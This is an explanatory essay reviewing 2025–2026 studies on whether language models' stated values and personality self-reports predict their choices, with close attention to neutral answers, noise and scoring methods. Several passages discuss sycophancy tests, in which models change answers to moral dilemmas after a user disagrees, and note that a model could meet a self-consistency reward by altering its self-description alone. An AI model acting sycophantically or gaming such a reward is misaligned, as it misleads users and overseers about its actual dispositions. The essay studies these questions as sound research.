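Forced choices probably add noise, because a model with no view on a question still has to answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affects the rank correlation between a model's stated ranking of values and the ranking implied by its choices. They tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To get the stated ranking, they had each model compare the values in pairs. To get the ranking from choices, they gave each model 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system has to pick one of two actions. A language model had labelled each action with the values that supported it, and those values scored a win whenever the model being tested picked that action.

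When models had to choose in both the value comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlations varied widely, and Llama 3.1 405B's was about 0.2. The researchers then let the models answer "equal" or "it depends" when comparing values, and left those answers out of the ranking. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7, and most other models' rose too. More capable models tended to have higher correlations, which they hadn't when forced to choose. But when the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlations for many models fell to around zero or below.

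The rise makes sense if many of the forced answers were arbitrary. The 16 values form 120 pairs, and the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and five wordings, making 1,200 questions. Between 48% and 100% of the answers were neutral, depending on the model. Leaving these out bases the ranking only on comparisons where the model chose one value over the other. The wording may also have helped. The new questions asked which value should take priority when two conflict, which is closer to a dilemma than a question in the original test about which value is more important to uphold. People's statements also predict their actions better when both concern closely matching situations.

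A more mechanical explanation for the fall is that frequent neutral answers leave few choices from which to rank a model's values. The researchers excluded a model from the comparison only if it was neutral more than 99% of the time. A model that was neutral in 98% of the dilemmas would be included with only 60 choices from which to rank 16 values, and the order would depend heavily on which dilemmas those happened to be. A correlation near zero here shows that so few choices are a poor basis for a ranking, not that the model acts against its values.

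A neutral answer is also hard to interpret. "It depends" may mean that the model has no preference, or that developers trained it to avoid taking sides. It may also be the correct answer, since privacy can matter more than truthfulness in one case and less in another. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure this indeterminacy instead of discarding it. At a minimum, researchers should report the share of answers used to calculate a correlation, because a correlation of 0.7 describes only the comparisons that remain after neutral answers are dropped.

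The researchers also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking of values into its system prompt and instructing it to always follow the higher-ranked value. The correlation did not reliably rise, and it fell in the Claude models. If the models had simply not been considering their stated values, the reminder should have helped. Either they did not follow the instruction, or they interpreted the dilemmas as involving different values from those in the labels. In the second case, the scoring would account for part of the gap.

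### Which comparisons with people are fair

Most of the human correlations compare people with one another, to see whether those with more favourable attitudes are more likely to act on them. Contreras's correlations do the same with models, whereas *Mind the Gap* compares 16 values within one model. The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose every model ranks honesty above wealth and acts accordingly. Statements and choices would match perfectly within each model, but there would be no differences between models to predict, just as there were almost none among the hotels and restaurants LaPiere visited.

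In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) made the comparison fairer by giving the same two tests to ten models and 47 people in the United States. A standard questionnaire measured how much they identified with ten values, such as security, tradition and power. The models and people then chose between four actions in dilemmas taken from Reddit, with each action written to express a different value. The correlation between the values they stated and the values their choices expressed was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

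Huang and colleagues calculated both figures across the ten values, so neither is comparable with the average correlation of 0.53 between people's intentions and behaviour. The two can be compared with each other, but they are too imprecise to show a difference. If we treat the ten values as a random sample, a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. The human figure also seems to come from average scores, which can match even when no individual is consistent, if some people act more generously than they claim and others less.

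The models' choices in the dilemmas were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Huang and colleagues attribute this to training that gives models the same values. But the models' choices also had a correlation of 0.99 with the average human choices, although individual people differed widely. Some values may simply produce better advice. In one dilemma, a mother is upset that her son's father plans to introduce the boy to a new girlfriend without consulting her. She could propose a meeting about their co-parenting agreement or use her position as a parent to insist on being consulted. Someone who cares a lot about power might still recommend the meeting.

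In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and behavioural tasks, then checked whether the traits predicted behaviour in the same direction as in people. For example, people with more self-control tend to take fewer risks, so a model that reports more self-control should turn over fewer cards in a gambling game. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the human direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that human personality tests are a poor guide to what these models do, but weaker evidence that the models' behaviour contradicts their answers, because an answer reporting high self-control doesn't specify how many cards the model will turn over.

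Much of the same team later asked models about specific acts, for example whether they intended to flip cards carefully in a particular game (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, 2026). When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between answers and behavior was 0.40 across tasks on risk, honesty and sycophancy. The researchers give a range of 0.25 to 0.50 for the correlation between people's intentions and behavior. Broad personality traits predicted almost nothing in the models, but they are weak predictors of specific acts in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20.

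The 0.40 average leaves out a fourth task, on implicit bias, where the correlation was −0.59, meaning that a stronger stated intention to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped answers. The researchers had expected this, because trying to suppress a bias can also backfire in people, but including the task lowers the average to 0.25. Comparing 0.40 to the human range is also a problem, because each correlation is across about 54 runs of one model under different settings. This is more like testing whether one person's plans on different days predict what she does on those days. The model also has its questionnaire answers in front of it when it acts.

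*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) suggests that a better standard is whether models depart from a single set of preferences more than people do on the same questions. People are far from perfectly consistent. When Huang and colleagues repeated a few dilemmas with the options in a different order, participants picked the same action only 69% of the time. A random chooser would do so 25% of the time, so the agreement corrected for chance (kappa) is about 0.59.

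### When agreement is high

A model with a preference should show high agreement between what it says and what it does, but a model without one could too. Developers train models both to say that they value honesty and to give honest answers, so a researcher who asks about honesty and then describes a chance to lie may get the same trained answer twice. Kocielnik and colleagues use the term "common-cause coupling" for cases in which something stable in the model shapes both its statements and its behaviour. A preference would be one such cause, but two separate habits from the same training could produce the same correlation.

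To distinguish a general preference from separate habits, a researcher could test the model in situations that training is unlikely to have covered. A general preference should still affect both what the model says and what it does, whereas separate habits should no longer produce words and actions that match. She could also test whether the model gives up something it normally pursues to get the outcome it prefers, since models in the writing competition ranked some outcomes highly without working harder for them.

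A model may also be consistent because its earlier statement is still in its context. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, the model's statements still predicted its behaviour on implicit bias and honesty, but the link collapsed for sycophancy. They measured sycophancy by whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after the user disagreed.

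Agreement can also depend on who does the scoring. Contreras found that models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models, but only at 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference was barely significant and could be due to chance. But language models may share an idea of what a good assistant is like, in which case a study that used only language models as judges would overstate how well self-descriptions match behaviour.

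Developers could train a model so that what it says about itself agrees with what it does. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that models should be more self-consistent, proposes rewarding a model when its description of its own traits fits its behaviour. The model could get this reward by changing either its behaviour or its description. Either change would make its statements more useful for predicting what it does, but the higher consistency rate would not show that it had gained a preference. A fairer test would measure consistency on kinds of behaviour left out of the training.

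### When agreement is low

A low consistency rate could come from noise, from questions that don't match, from a change of persona, or from the lack of any preference. Each should produce a different pattern when the researcher repeats or changes the test.

| Cause | If the researcher repeats each measure | What should raise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Answers vary, but large batches give the same ranking | Averaging over more answers and wordings |
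| Mismatched questions | Statements and choices both stay stable | Asking about the particular act instead of a general value |
| Change of persona | Statements and choices are each stable in their own setting | Asking about values partway through the task |
| No preference | Answers follow the wording or order, or become neutral when the model may decline | Nothing that keeps the same options and leaves the model free to choose |

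Asking a more specific question partway through a task would change both the question and the context in which the model answers it. To tell whether an inconsistency comes from mismatched questions or a change of persona, the researcher needs to ask each kind of question, general and specific, both in a new conversation and partway through the task. To avoid influencing the model's later choices, she can copy the conversation partway through, ask the question in the copy and let the original continue.

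Existing studies make some of these explanations less likely in particular cases. Noise does not explain the result for guardedness, because both measures were fairly reliable. On the sycophancy task, however, the models' behaviour did not repeat from one conversation to another, so there was nothing stable for their statements to predict. Mismatched questions are part of the problem, since specific questions predicted behaviour better than broad traits did. But *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested 25 models on scenarios derived from the questionnaire statements themselves, and self-descriptions still poorly predicted which models showed more of a trait.

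The simulator view predicts that a new persona will change a model's self-description and behavior together, but the evidence is mixed. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models described themselves as much more agreeable but did not reliably become more sycophantic. Sycophancy is an imperfect test of agreeableness, since agreeable people are not always sycophants. A persona with strong self-control also did not reliably make the models take fewer risks. In the experiments by Gilg and colleagues, assigned personas did change which tasks a model chose. Persona instructions may therefore affect choices between tasks more than they affect habits such as giving in to a user.

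Inattention also seems unlikely to be the main cause, because more reasoning should reduce it. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared the values models stated with the dialogue they wrote in 4,941 scenarios. The two still differed when the models reasoned explicitly about their values. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue brought it closer to the stated values more reliably than intervening in the reasoning did.

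Models gave many neutral answers in *Mind the Gap*, so they may have no general preference between some of these values. A commenter on Nottingham's review of earlier studies suspects that a model's strong preferences would be about repetitive work or meaningless text, not about whether privacy matters more than justice. If so, a low consistency rate on a list of human values would be weak evidence that the model has no preferences. A better test might be to ask a model which kinds of task it prefers, then compare its answers with the tasks it picks in separate conversations where it has to do what it picks. Its answers and choices would then be about the same thing.
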